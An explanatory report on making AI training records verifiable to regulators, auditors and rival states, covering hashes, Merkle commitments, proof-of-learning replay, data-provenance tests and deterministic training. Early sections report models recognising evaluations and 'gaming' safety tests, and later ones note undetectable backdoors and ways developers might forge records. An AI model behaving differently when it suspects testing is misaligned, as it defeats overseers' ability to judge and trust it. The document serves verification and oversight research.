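# Verifiable records of AI training runs as evidence for outside parties

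## What a training record contains and who has to be convinced

A training record is the stored evidence of how a developer made an AI model: the code and settings, the data and their order, the random seeds, the copies of the model saved during training, and the amount of computing power used. Developers already keep much of this because they need it to restart a run after a crash or to work out why a model got worse. The record is verifiable if an outside party can check it without taking the developer's word. For instance, a regulator might want to know whether a run stayed under a legal limit on computing power, or an auditor might want to know whether the data included private medical files.

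Claims about how the most advanced models were trained are still largely self-reported. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting of more than 100 researchers on the verification of AI development, notes that outside evaluators often have limited visibility into how developers build models, and lists evidence about training itself as a direction for future research. Outsiders instead get written accounts from developers. For example, one step in the safety argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the specific training processes behind the company's models were somewhat unlikely to have produced unknown, pervasive misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies at odds with what the developer intended. Anthropic published the report with redactions, and an ordinary reader has no independent way to confirm what those processes were.

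A few developers publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model released with enough data, code and intermediate copies for outsiders to retrace every stage of its development. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained on AMD hardware. Companies with valuable models to protect are unlikely to do the same. Much of the work on verification aims to provide some of the same assurance without publication.

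Current models often consider that they are being tested, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes it harder to rely on tests of the finished model instead of evidence about its training. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how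 far, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. Test results are therefore only a loose guide to behavior in real use, and they can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. A training record is attractive because most of its contents do not depend on how the model interprets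 its situation.

### A training run, step by step

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training starts from initial weights that the code draws at random. The random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the initial weights.

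Then a loop begins. The code takes a batch of training examples, runs the model on them and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

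where θ(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Large runs use a more elaborate rule, the optimizer, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. A run may take thousands or millions of such steps.

Each training step is a fixed calculation from the current weights, the optimizer's state, the next batch, the settings, the code and the seed. (On real chips, results can differ slightly because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.) Someone else can therefore repeat part of the run and compare results, if the developer saved a checkpoint to start from. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state. At four bytes a number, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 280 gigabytes, and the two running averages that the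 common Adam optimizer keeps for each weight take up another 560, so developers don't save a checkpoint at every step.

The training loop runs in several stages, each on different material. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as exemplary answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

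The fully documented Olmo 3 family shows how training branches in practice. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) traces a shared base through pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Training then splits into two branches, one for a reasoning model and one for an instruction-following model. The instruction model gets an extra round of fine-tuning before both models train on pairs of better and worse answers and then go through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning consists of two separate workloads, a generator that writes the attempts and a trainer that updates the weights. The developers also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data and filter prompts for the later stages.

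All this makes a record harder to keep than it would be for the simple loop. The run creates its reinforcement learning data as it goes, so the developer cannot list them beforehand. Other models may have written part of the fine-tuning data, and those models have training histories of their own. Some runs also start from weights that another company released. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that the leading open research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers had built on models whose makers do not reveal the pretraining data. Even an exact record of such a run can contain nothing about pretraining, the stage that used most of the data.

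*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training record should contain: the identity and versions of the datasets and how the code sampled from them; the training scripts and configuration; the software environment; the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and seeds; the type of chip and its drivers; the start and end times; and fingerprints of the logs and the finished model. The record is meant to tie claims to exact files, so a fingerprint is enough for some items, such as the seeds. A verifier who wants to repeat part of the run needs the actual values, as well as checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for policing large training runs, therefore has the developer store a transcript of training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints for every model. Developers also adjust settings during a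 run, so the record needs a log of what happened, even if they filed a plan at the start.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

A developer will rarely want to hand all of this over, and a verifier will worry that the developer might rewrite it later. Cryptographic hashes help with both problems. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. For example, SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, and everything described below depends on this.

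A developer can commit to a file by sending a verifier its hash. Later the developer reveals the file, the verifier hashes it, and a match shows that the file has not changed since the commitment. Before the file is revealed, the verifier learns almost nothing about its contents. If the file is easy to guess, however, the verifier could hash guesses and compare them with the commitment. Developers prevent this by adding a long random value to the file before hashing and revealing that value with the file.

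Hashing a billion documents as one file would mean revealing all of them to prove anything about one. A Merkle tree avoids that. Take four documents, D1 to D4, and write H for the hash function:

- hash each document: h1 = H(D1), h2 = H(D2), h3 = H(D3), h4 = H(D4)
- hash the results in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- hash those two together: root = H(h12, h34)

The developer gives the verifier only the root. To show later that D3 was in the collection, the developer reveals D3, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3 from the document, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34, then compares this root with the one received at the start. D1, D2 and D4 stay private. Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a billion documents needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

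The same device works for checkpoints. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training behind scientific results, the researcher commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data with a single Merkle root, and keeps only the stretches that the checker later picks. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking hired training providers, selects random parts of the run for audit only after the provider has committed to the whole run. A provider who knew the selection in advance could do those parts honestly and fake the rest.

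In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for small models, a verifier uploads a dataset or a model and learns whether its hash matches the one in the training record. A match shows that the two files are the same, but not that training used the file in the way the record describes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) goes further with a ledger in which entries list the documents in a batch and a commitment to the updated weights. Hashes link the entries, so a later edit to any entry breaks the chain from that point on. But the ledger is not designed to prove that each update was calculated correctly, so a developer could fill it with invented entries from the first day without breaking the chain.

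### Who has to be convinced

Shavit frames the problem as one between a prover, here the developer, and a verifier, and treats the developer as what cryptographers call a covert adversary. Such an adversary may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This middle assumption is useful because nobody needs cryptography to check a wholly honest developer, and a check won't deter a developer that doesn't mind being exposed.

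How much the verifier can take for granted varies widely. A regulator checking a domestic company can rely on the government's power to fine or prosecute. Governments already require firms in other industries to keep records that prove compliance, such as records of financial transactions. Where disclosure and audit laws cover training records, people who sign a false entry risk legal penalties, so the regulator does not have to depend on the technical check alone.

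An auditor hired by the developer has only the powers its contract grants. The developer decides what the auditor sees, and outside evaluators often have few resources. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor may have private tests that would lose their value if the developer saw them. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described technical set-ups in which neither side has to show the other its material. The public or a customer must also be convinced that the auditor examined what the certificate describes.

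Two rival states share no court, and each must expect the other to use its intelligence services to defeat verification. Shavit wants the system to detect violations even when government hackers try to get round it. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* doubted that evidence from trusted chips would be enough alone when the adversary owns the data centre. Inspectors could also be spies, so *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a researcher's post, calls for ways to detect dishonesty from outside without leaking sensitive data. The START treaties are a precedent from arms control, under which Russia let the United States inspect its missiles at random in return for certainty about American ones. There is some support for an equivalent for AI. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, which builds verification tools and so has an interest,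 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on technology for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Four questions about a record

"Can this record be trusted?" runs together four questions, and an answer to one says little about the others.

Outside parties need to know whether the recorded code, run on the recorded data, produced the model's weights. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification, which checks a stated claim, such as that a model was trained on a given dataset, from assessment, which sets out to discover what a system is like, including what it was trained on. They also warn that a clean dataset proves little by itself, because the developer may have trained on another one. The main tools are proof-of-learning, in which the verifier repeats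 selected parts of the run; cryptographic proofs of the calculation; and attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it ran. None of them ensures that the inputs are accurate. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can prove which website the report came from, but not that the report is correct.

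Coverage is the question of whether the record is complete. A developer could hand over a flawless record of pretraining and leave out a week of reinforcement learning that followed. Proving that no other training happened is difficult, so Shavit proposes accounting for the specialised chips and having the developer show what those chips were doing instead. This method can miss unregistered older chips or a small fine-tuning run on consumer hardware.

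Outside parties also need to know whether the recorded model is the one in use. Someone who uses a model through a website sees only its answers, and the developer may have updated the weights since the audit. Proving which version is running looks feasible with current methods, according to the workshop, and Anthropic has committed to a prototype that would tie outputs to a specific set of weights. But Reuel and colleagues observe that a product such as ChatGPT consists of several models and filters that change over time, perhaps more often than anyone can audit them.

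According to Shavit, monitoring could reveal facts relevant to safety, including the total compute, whether the text included code for cyberattacks, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, and how the model scored on agreed tests. A rule could combine these, for example by capping the test scores of any model that had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code. But Shavit concedes that nobody could yet reliably predict a model's practical capabilities from the scale of its training, which makes the thresholds hard to choose. A model's dispositions are even harder to predict. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. People could therefore read a true, complete record that is attached to the right model and still not know what the model will do.

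## Checking a run by repeating parts of it

To check whether the recorded code and data produced a model's weights, verifiers repeat short stretches of training between saved checkpoints. Repeating the whole run is too expensive to do often. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Small numerical differences between machines also build up over a long run, so even a faithful repetition can end with different weights.

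### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set out the first scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. During training the developer saves:

- the weights after every k steps
- the index numbers of the examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples
- the settings in force at each step, such as the learning rate

The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. Nobody else can then copy the record and claim to have had it first. The verifier proceeds as follows:

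1. Check that the starting weights are legitimate.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In each epoch (one full pass through the data), pick the Q segments with the largest moves.
3. For each of these segments, load the checkpoint W(t), check the batches against their hashes, and run k steps of training to get new weights W′(t+k).
4. Accept the segment if d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ. If any segment fails, reject the record.

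Here d is a measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates because updates in an honest run tend to be small, and errors in a forged record should be easiest to see where the weights change sharply.

The verifier reruns Q × k steps per epoch. If the developer saves ten checkpoints per epoch and the verifier reruns one segment per epoch, the verifier repeats a tenth of the original training. Saving fewer checkpoints cuts storage but makes every segment longer, a trade-off that *OVIG* also leaves to whoever deploys it. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a thousand full checkpoints would take up 840 terabytes.

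The tolerance δ has to be larger than the error of an honest rerun and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 pictures. Rerunning a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between independent models. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 96% of that distance. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below the distance between independent models, which leaves room for a workable δ.

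The scheme was originally designed to settle who owns a model. A thief who copies the finished weights has no record of the training, so a court could ask both claimants for one. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computation as honest training. They also intended the scheme for companies that spread training over machines they do not control and want to check the work.

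### From ownership to regulation

Checking a training record is harder for a regulator than for a court deciding who owns a model. The thief in an ownership dispute has only the finished model and wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding a forbidden run has the true record and may be willing to pay for a second run's worth of computing to produce a false one. Shavit named the regulator's problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript and made replay one part of a larger monitoring system.

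In this system, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage at random times and keeps a hash of it that the developer cannot change. An inspector later reads the hash from the chip. The developer must then produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them, and the verifier replays selected segments of that record. Governments would also keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random and notice if any are missing.

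Large runs occupy many chips, so inspectors need to examine only some of them. Suppose the legal limit is the computing power used to train GPT-3, and a developer with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses twice that much. If the illegal half of the run is done in 30 days, it occupies about 121 chips, or 12% of the stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one from the illegal half. Inspecting one chip at random then has about an 11.5% chance of finding evidence, and around 20 inspections a month give a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Shavit calculates that this requires 243 inspections a year. If the limit were set at the level of Google's PaLM, which took eight times as much computing power, 29 a year would be enough.

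Covering the whole world would take far more inspections. Shavit estimated about 232,000 a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. That would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

To keep the developer's data and weights private, Shavit proposes doing the replay in a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the record, then supplies the real files inside the cluster. The verifier has an advantage because the developer must commit to a record without knowing which tests will follow, and inspectors can keep some tests secret.

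### Why the starting weights matter

Replay can show that each checkpoint follows from the one before, but not what happened before the first checkpoint. A developer could train a model on forbidden data, present the result as the starting weights of a short run that follows the rules, and hand over the record of only that short run. Every segment would replay correctly. In the same way, a developer could report one long run over a legal limit as several short runs under it.

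Jia and colleagues therefore tested whether the starting weights looked random. Their test compares the values in each layer with the distribution from which the developer claims to have drawn them. It detects ordinary training after only a few steps. ResNet-20 failed after seven steps on average and the larger ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing. But Choi and colleagues note that requiring the weights only to look random leaves a dishonest developer too much freedom. Shavit proposes requiring the developer to generate the weights from a short seed with a publicly known generator, so that the verifier can regenerate them and compare.

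Many runs legitimately start from an existing model. Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust for these runs, in which the starting model has its own verified record, and so on back to random weights. The longer the chain, the more likely it is that at least one honest record will fail verification. If each of five honest records has a 99% chance of passing, the chance that all five pass is about 95%. The chain also can't be completed if it includes downloaded weights that have no record.

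### Proof-of-Training-Data

Shavit left open how a verifier could tell a true record from a false one. Choi and colleagues addressed the data part of this problem. In their setup, a developer trains on a dataset D*, obtains weights W*, and reports a dataset D to the verifier. A Proof-of-Training-Data protocol must, with high probability, accept a true report and reject any report with D ≠ D* that the developer could feasibly construct, even if constructing it takes more computation than the original training.

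The definition has two requirements. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find another dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on the reported data. Choi and colleagues offer practical tests for both but do not claim to have proved that their protocol meets the definition.

For uniqueness, they tie the random seed to the data. With H for the hash function and d₁ to dₙ for the training examples, the seed is

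s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where r is a random number that the developer picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Any change to the data changes both. The developer therefore has to fix the data before it can know what state the model will be in when it reaches any given example, and cannot tailor the examples to produce a chosen result. The last examples in the order stay out of training and serve as a comparison set that neither side selected.

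The developer could still try many values of r. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would not help, because large networks that start from different weights end up with very different weights after training. They acknowledge that the argument fails for some simple models.

The test for faithfulness uses a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on some examples, it does slightly better on them than on similar examples it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the advantage is

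M(d, W) = average loss on the comparison set − loss on d

and its jump over segment i is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W(i)) − M(d, W(i−1))

If the developer used the listed examples between checkpoints i−1 and i, their advantage should jump over that interval. The verifier only needs to run the model on a sample of examples, which takes about a third as much computation per example as training. The protocol requires four such sets of loss calculations, each on the equivalent of 1% of the data, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training computation.

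The same measurements limit how much of the listed data the developer could have skipped. For example, a threshold can be set so that 10% of the comparison examples have a smaller jump. Skipped examples should fall below that threshold about 10% of the time, while examples the model trained on should rarely do so. If 4% of the listed examples fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of the list, because skipping that many would be enough to put 4% of the list below the threshold.

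Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the advantage for each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after that stretch. They found the same pattern in the published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and it was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one.

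False records did not fit the pattern. When a record joined two separate runs, the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before the join. Invented checkpoints had no peak, which was visible with 1% of the data. In tests with 20 random seeds, the limit on skipped data distinguished honest segments from those with as little as 5% missing, but it was too loose to be useful on the smallest Pythia model. All these models are tiny by current standards. The effect grew with model size but weakened towards the end of training.

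The overfitting test is much weaker at finding data the developer added without reporting, because the verifier can measure the advantage only on examples it knows about. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more text from the code-sharing site GitHub to one segment of the GPT-2 run, and the test showed no difference in either case. Replaying the segment on the reported data did reveal the additions, because the result was measurably far from the recorded checkpoint. The altered segments also stood out because the weights had moved further than in neighbouring segments.

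The full protocol therefore runs the tests that need little compute on every segment, then replays the segments that look suspicious and some chosen at random. Small amounts of data added to a few segments could still go unnoticed, so the protocol cannot rule out training on a few copyrighted works or on a small set of examples that plants a backdoor. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the seed must be computed from training data that do not exist yet.

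### The arithmetic of random checks

Call a step false if its recorded result does not follow from its recorded inputs. If the verifier replays each step with probability p, and k steps are false, the probability that all of them escape is

(1 − p)^k

If each step has a p = 1% chance of being replayed, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time. The chance that every false step goes undetected falls to about 37% with 100 false steps and under 1% with 500. The verifier has a 95% chance of catching at least one if there are about 300. The *ReplayAudit* paper (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing hired fine-tuning providers, also gives the exact figures for replaying a fixed number of steps. Replaying 10 of 200 steps catches a single false step 5% of the time, and at least one of ten false steps 41% of the time.

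If a share s of a run's segments is false and the verifier draws n segments at random, the record passes with a probability of at most (1 − s)^n. This bound does not depend on the length of the run. When 10% of the segments are false, 29 draws give a 95% chance of detection whether the run has a thousand segments or a million.

*SciCheck* compared this bound with measurements on small models of up to 500,000 parameters, using ten draws per run. For records with 10% of the training missing, the bound on the pass rate was 35%, and the measured rate was 31–49%. With 30% missing, the bound was 3% and the measured rate was 2–4%. With 50% missing, the bound was 0.1% and no records passed.

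The calculation assumes that the developer committed to the whole record before learning which parts the verifier would check. *SciCheck* identifies a gap in its own design when the verifier announces a fixed number of draws gradually during training, because the developer can then tell when the last draw has been made and that no later segment will be checked. The verifier can avoid this by deciding independently for each segment, with the same probability, whether to check it, so that the developer can't use past draws to predict future ones.

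It also assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it. If replay exposes a false step only half the time, the probability that 100 false steps all go undetected at p = 1% rises from 37% to 61%. In the *SciCheck* tests, one false record passed even though the verifier had selected a partly fabricated segment, because most of the segment was genuine and the tolerance was loose.

In the formula, k can count individual false steps only if each falls in a different segment. If 100 false steps sit in the same segment, a verifier who replays 1% of all segments has only a 1% chance of catching them, so k should then count segments with false steps. Replaying later steps does not reveal the falsification either, because a step that follows correctly from a falsified state will replay correctly, as Xia and colleagues explain.

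Random checks limit how much of a run can be false, but they don't reliably rule out a small, deliberate change. In the *SciCheck* runs, they had a 1.5–12% chance of detecting a single altered segment. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead checks a record of every update.

### Repairs to the early scheme

The 2021 version of proof-of-learning accepted false records that took less computation to produce than honest training, because it allowed small mismatches in replayed segments and chose those segments predictably. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changed both. The protocol assigns the random seed, so the developer and verifier process the same batches in the same order and should get matching results. The developer posts a hash of the weights after every stage of training, and the verifier then uses its own secret to draw the stages it will replay.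 The seed also depends on the developer's identity, which makes it harder for a thief to pass off someone else's run as their own.

Zhao and colleagues aim to make cheating unprofitable for a provider paid to train a model, rather than to catch every false record. Suppose the provider does 90% of the work and the verifier replays ten random stages. The provider saves 10% of the cost but passes only about 35% of the time, so it loses about 65% of the payment on average. The number of stages to replay grows much more slowly than the run, so checking makes up a smaller share of the cost of larger runs. The same reasoning applies to regulation only if the penalty outweighs what the developer gains from a forbidden model, which could be far more than the savings on computing.

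If the system deters all cheating, a paid verifier can save money by approving everything without checking it, which removes the deterrent. Zhao and colleagues' scheme therefore includes harmless deviations in the record, called "flags", and rewards the verifier for finding them. *SEDULity* (2025) uses a group of verifiers who each draw their own stages to replay. If one reports a false stage, the others replay it as well.

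Random draws can favor steps that look unusual. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how unusual the reported changes in loss and weights are, draw most of their sample at random from the top 15%, and draw the rest from all remaining steps. When the false steps used four times the agreed learning rate, this cut the time for an audit with a 90% chance of drawing at least one false step by 49% or 67%, depending on how many there were. When the false steps were skipped updates, none ranked in the top 15% and the audit took 38% longer. A real verifier would not know in advance which case applied, and the ranking depends on reports that the provider writes.

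Xia and colleagues also require replayed weights to match the record exactly, rather than within a tolerance. This is possible only if each checkpoint holds everything that affects the next step, including the optimizer's averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. In a test on 100 steps of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, they planted three false entries in the record and drew ten steps at random to check. The verifier accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, for which the provider had reported an update of size zero. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363. If all ten steps had passed, the audit would have shown only that those steps agreed with the record.

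*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for disputes over who owns a model that does not require access to the private training data. The verifier constructs artificial data that would move the weights along the recorded path, trains new models on that data, and measures their accuracy. Data constructed from a forged record should produce less accurate models. The claimant whose record yields the most accurate models wins, so the method suits disputes between rival claimants better than inspections of a single developer.

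Reuel and colleagues still listed as an open problem a proof-of-learning that scales up and withstands determined cheating. Hardware is another obstacle, since a verifier may be unable to buy machines like a leading developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier would then apply the same tests inside that segment, and they would repeat this until the remaining piece was small enough for the verifier to replay on its own hardware.

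## Making repeated computation match exactly, and recording every step

Replay gives the clearest result when an honest rerun matches the record exactly, because any difference then needs an explanation. If honest reruns vary, the verifier has to allow a tolerance, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Ordinary training software does not guarantee an exact match, even with the same code, data and seed.

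### Why the same step can give different numbers

Computers do most of the arithmetic in training with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by an AI company, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

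In the upper line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer stores for 10²⁰, so it disappears. The company also added up eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero. But each training step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences can grow, as they did when Jia and colleagues repeated whole runs.

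A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores. Some programs let each core add its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this rarely happens when a language model calculates its output. But it does happen in common code for calculating the gradient (the backward pass) in the attention layers, which relate each token of a text to the others.

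The result for one example can also depend on how many others the chip is processing, because software often splits up a sum differently for small and large batches. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning. *Detent* (2026), which describes a system for making such results repeatable, notes that the generator and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

The type of chip also affects the result, because GPUs with different core counts and memory divide up the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type produced identical weights, but runs on different types did not.

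### What exact repetition costs

Developers can fix the order of the additions, and some already do so to help with debugging. If the loss jumps during a run, engineers have a much better chance of finding the cause when they can repeat the run exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes repeatable code for pretraining, later training and everyday use, with minimal loss of speed. In the backward pass of attention, for example, each group of cores adds up its own subtotal, and the chip then combines the subtotals in a fixed order.

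Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, needed exactly repeatable training for a cryptographic checking scheme. They measured how much it slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each step was 1.6% slower for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% slower for 4,096 and 8.2% slower for 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass of attention, so the slowdown could be larger still for longer sequences. If the same percentages held for a $100 million run, repeatability would add between $1.6 million and $8.2 million to the cost.

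In this test, each GPU stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest as needed. The largest runs often add tensor parallelism, which splits the calculation within each layer across several GPUs. The GPUs must then add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this addition stopped being repeatable for messages larger than 128 megabytes. The settings that fixed the problem cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 64% or 89%.

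They estimate that even the smaller loss could add 6–10% to the time per step, but elsewhere in the same paper they expect little effect in practice, because GPUs can calculate while exchanging results. They have not yet tested this in full training, and propose writing special code for the additions. Thinking Machines Lab states that additions inside Nvidia's network switches are repeatable on H100-generation chips with recent software, so the problem may depend on the software version.

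In reinforcement learning, text generation must also be repeatable, which adds overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts this overhead at 34% in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, down from 62% with the code Thinking Machines Lab had released. *Detent* reports speeds close to those of ordinary software.

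Engineers disagree about whether whole fleets of training machines could meet this standard. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a checking system that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres. In the discussion of that proposal, a critic objected that every piece of software has to be repeatable at once: the maths libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, the custom code and the data pipeline. A single exception breaks the match, and a routine update can introduce one unnoticed. Honest developers would bear the same burden as dishonest ones, so they would have a reason to move serious work to machines outside the system. A defender replied that repeatable results are already normal when people run models under fixed conditions, and that developers increasingly want them in training as well. The critic accepted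 this argument for running models but not for training.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition of large models a tractable engineering problem, but it bases this on results from running models rather than training them. DeepSeek's models are better evidence because their repeatable code covers training too. But *Determinism and reproducibility*, AMD's guide to training on its chips, supports the critic. AMD's engineers trained a small test version of DeepSeek-V4 twice with all the deterministic settings on, and the runs still didn't match because of two parts of the code written for that model. A developer that designs for repeatability from the start can apparently achieve it with modest overhead, but may lose it by moving the same model to other chips.

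Faulty hardware can also cause a mismatch in an honest run, so the developer and the verifier need to agree beforehand on how to tell a fault from cheating.

### Retraining only after a complaint

Once honest runs match exactly, a verifier can leave most of them alone. In optimistic verification, everyone accepts a run unless an auditor objects, and the auditor then has to show where it went wrong. Srivastava and colleagues designed a version for customers who pay a company to train a model:

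1. The company hashes the weights at regular intervals during training and combines the hashes into a Merkle root.
2. If the customer becomes suspicious, an auditor gets the data, settings and seed, repeats the whole run, and calculates a root in the same way.
3. If the two roots match, the company passes. If they differ, the auditor compares the hashes for the first half of the run. A difference there means that the earliest mismatch is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half. The auditor keeps halving the search until a single interval is left.
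4. A judge repeats that interval, starting from the last weights on which both sides agree.

With 1,024 intervals, the search takes ten comparisons, so a judge who lacks the computing power to repeat the whole run can still settle the dispute. The procedure also exposes an auditor who raises a false alarm. A company that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

The auditor may own a different type of GPU from the company's, and then the weights would not match even if the company was honest. Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by calculating at a higher precision than the finished model needs and rounding the results of each layer. Rounding removes most small differences, but not when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. When a result might be near a boundary,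 the company logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

The researchers tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor reproduced the weights exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. Training took the company 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which entries an auditor will need.

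Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training, which runs across many machines, to later work. The extra precision would probably slow such training more, since large runs get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic. The company can also slightly influence the result through its rounding choices. It could not use them to train on different data, but their full effect is still unknown.

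The scheme needs at least one honest auditor with enough computing power to repeat the run. That auditor also has to see the data and, if the company is fine-tuning a secret model, the model's weights. A company and its customer might find an auditor they both trust with these, but two rival states probably could not.

Later systems, such as OVIG and ReplayAudit, avoid the full rerun by checking only selected parts. Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026) use random audits in a similar way for training shared among many parties. *Training Witnesses* includes their method in its comparisons and criticises it because saving and replaying the full training state takes substantial resources on both sides.

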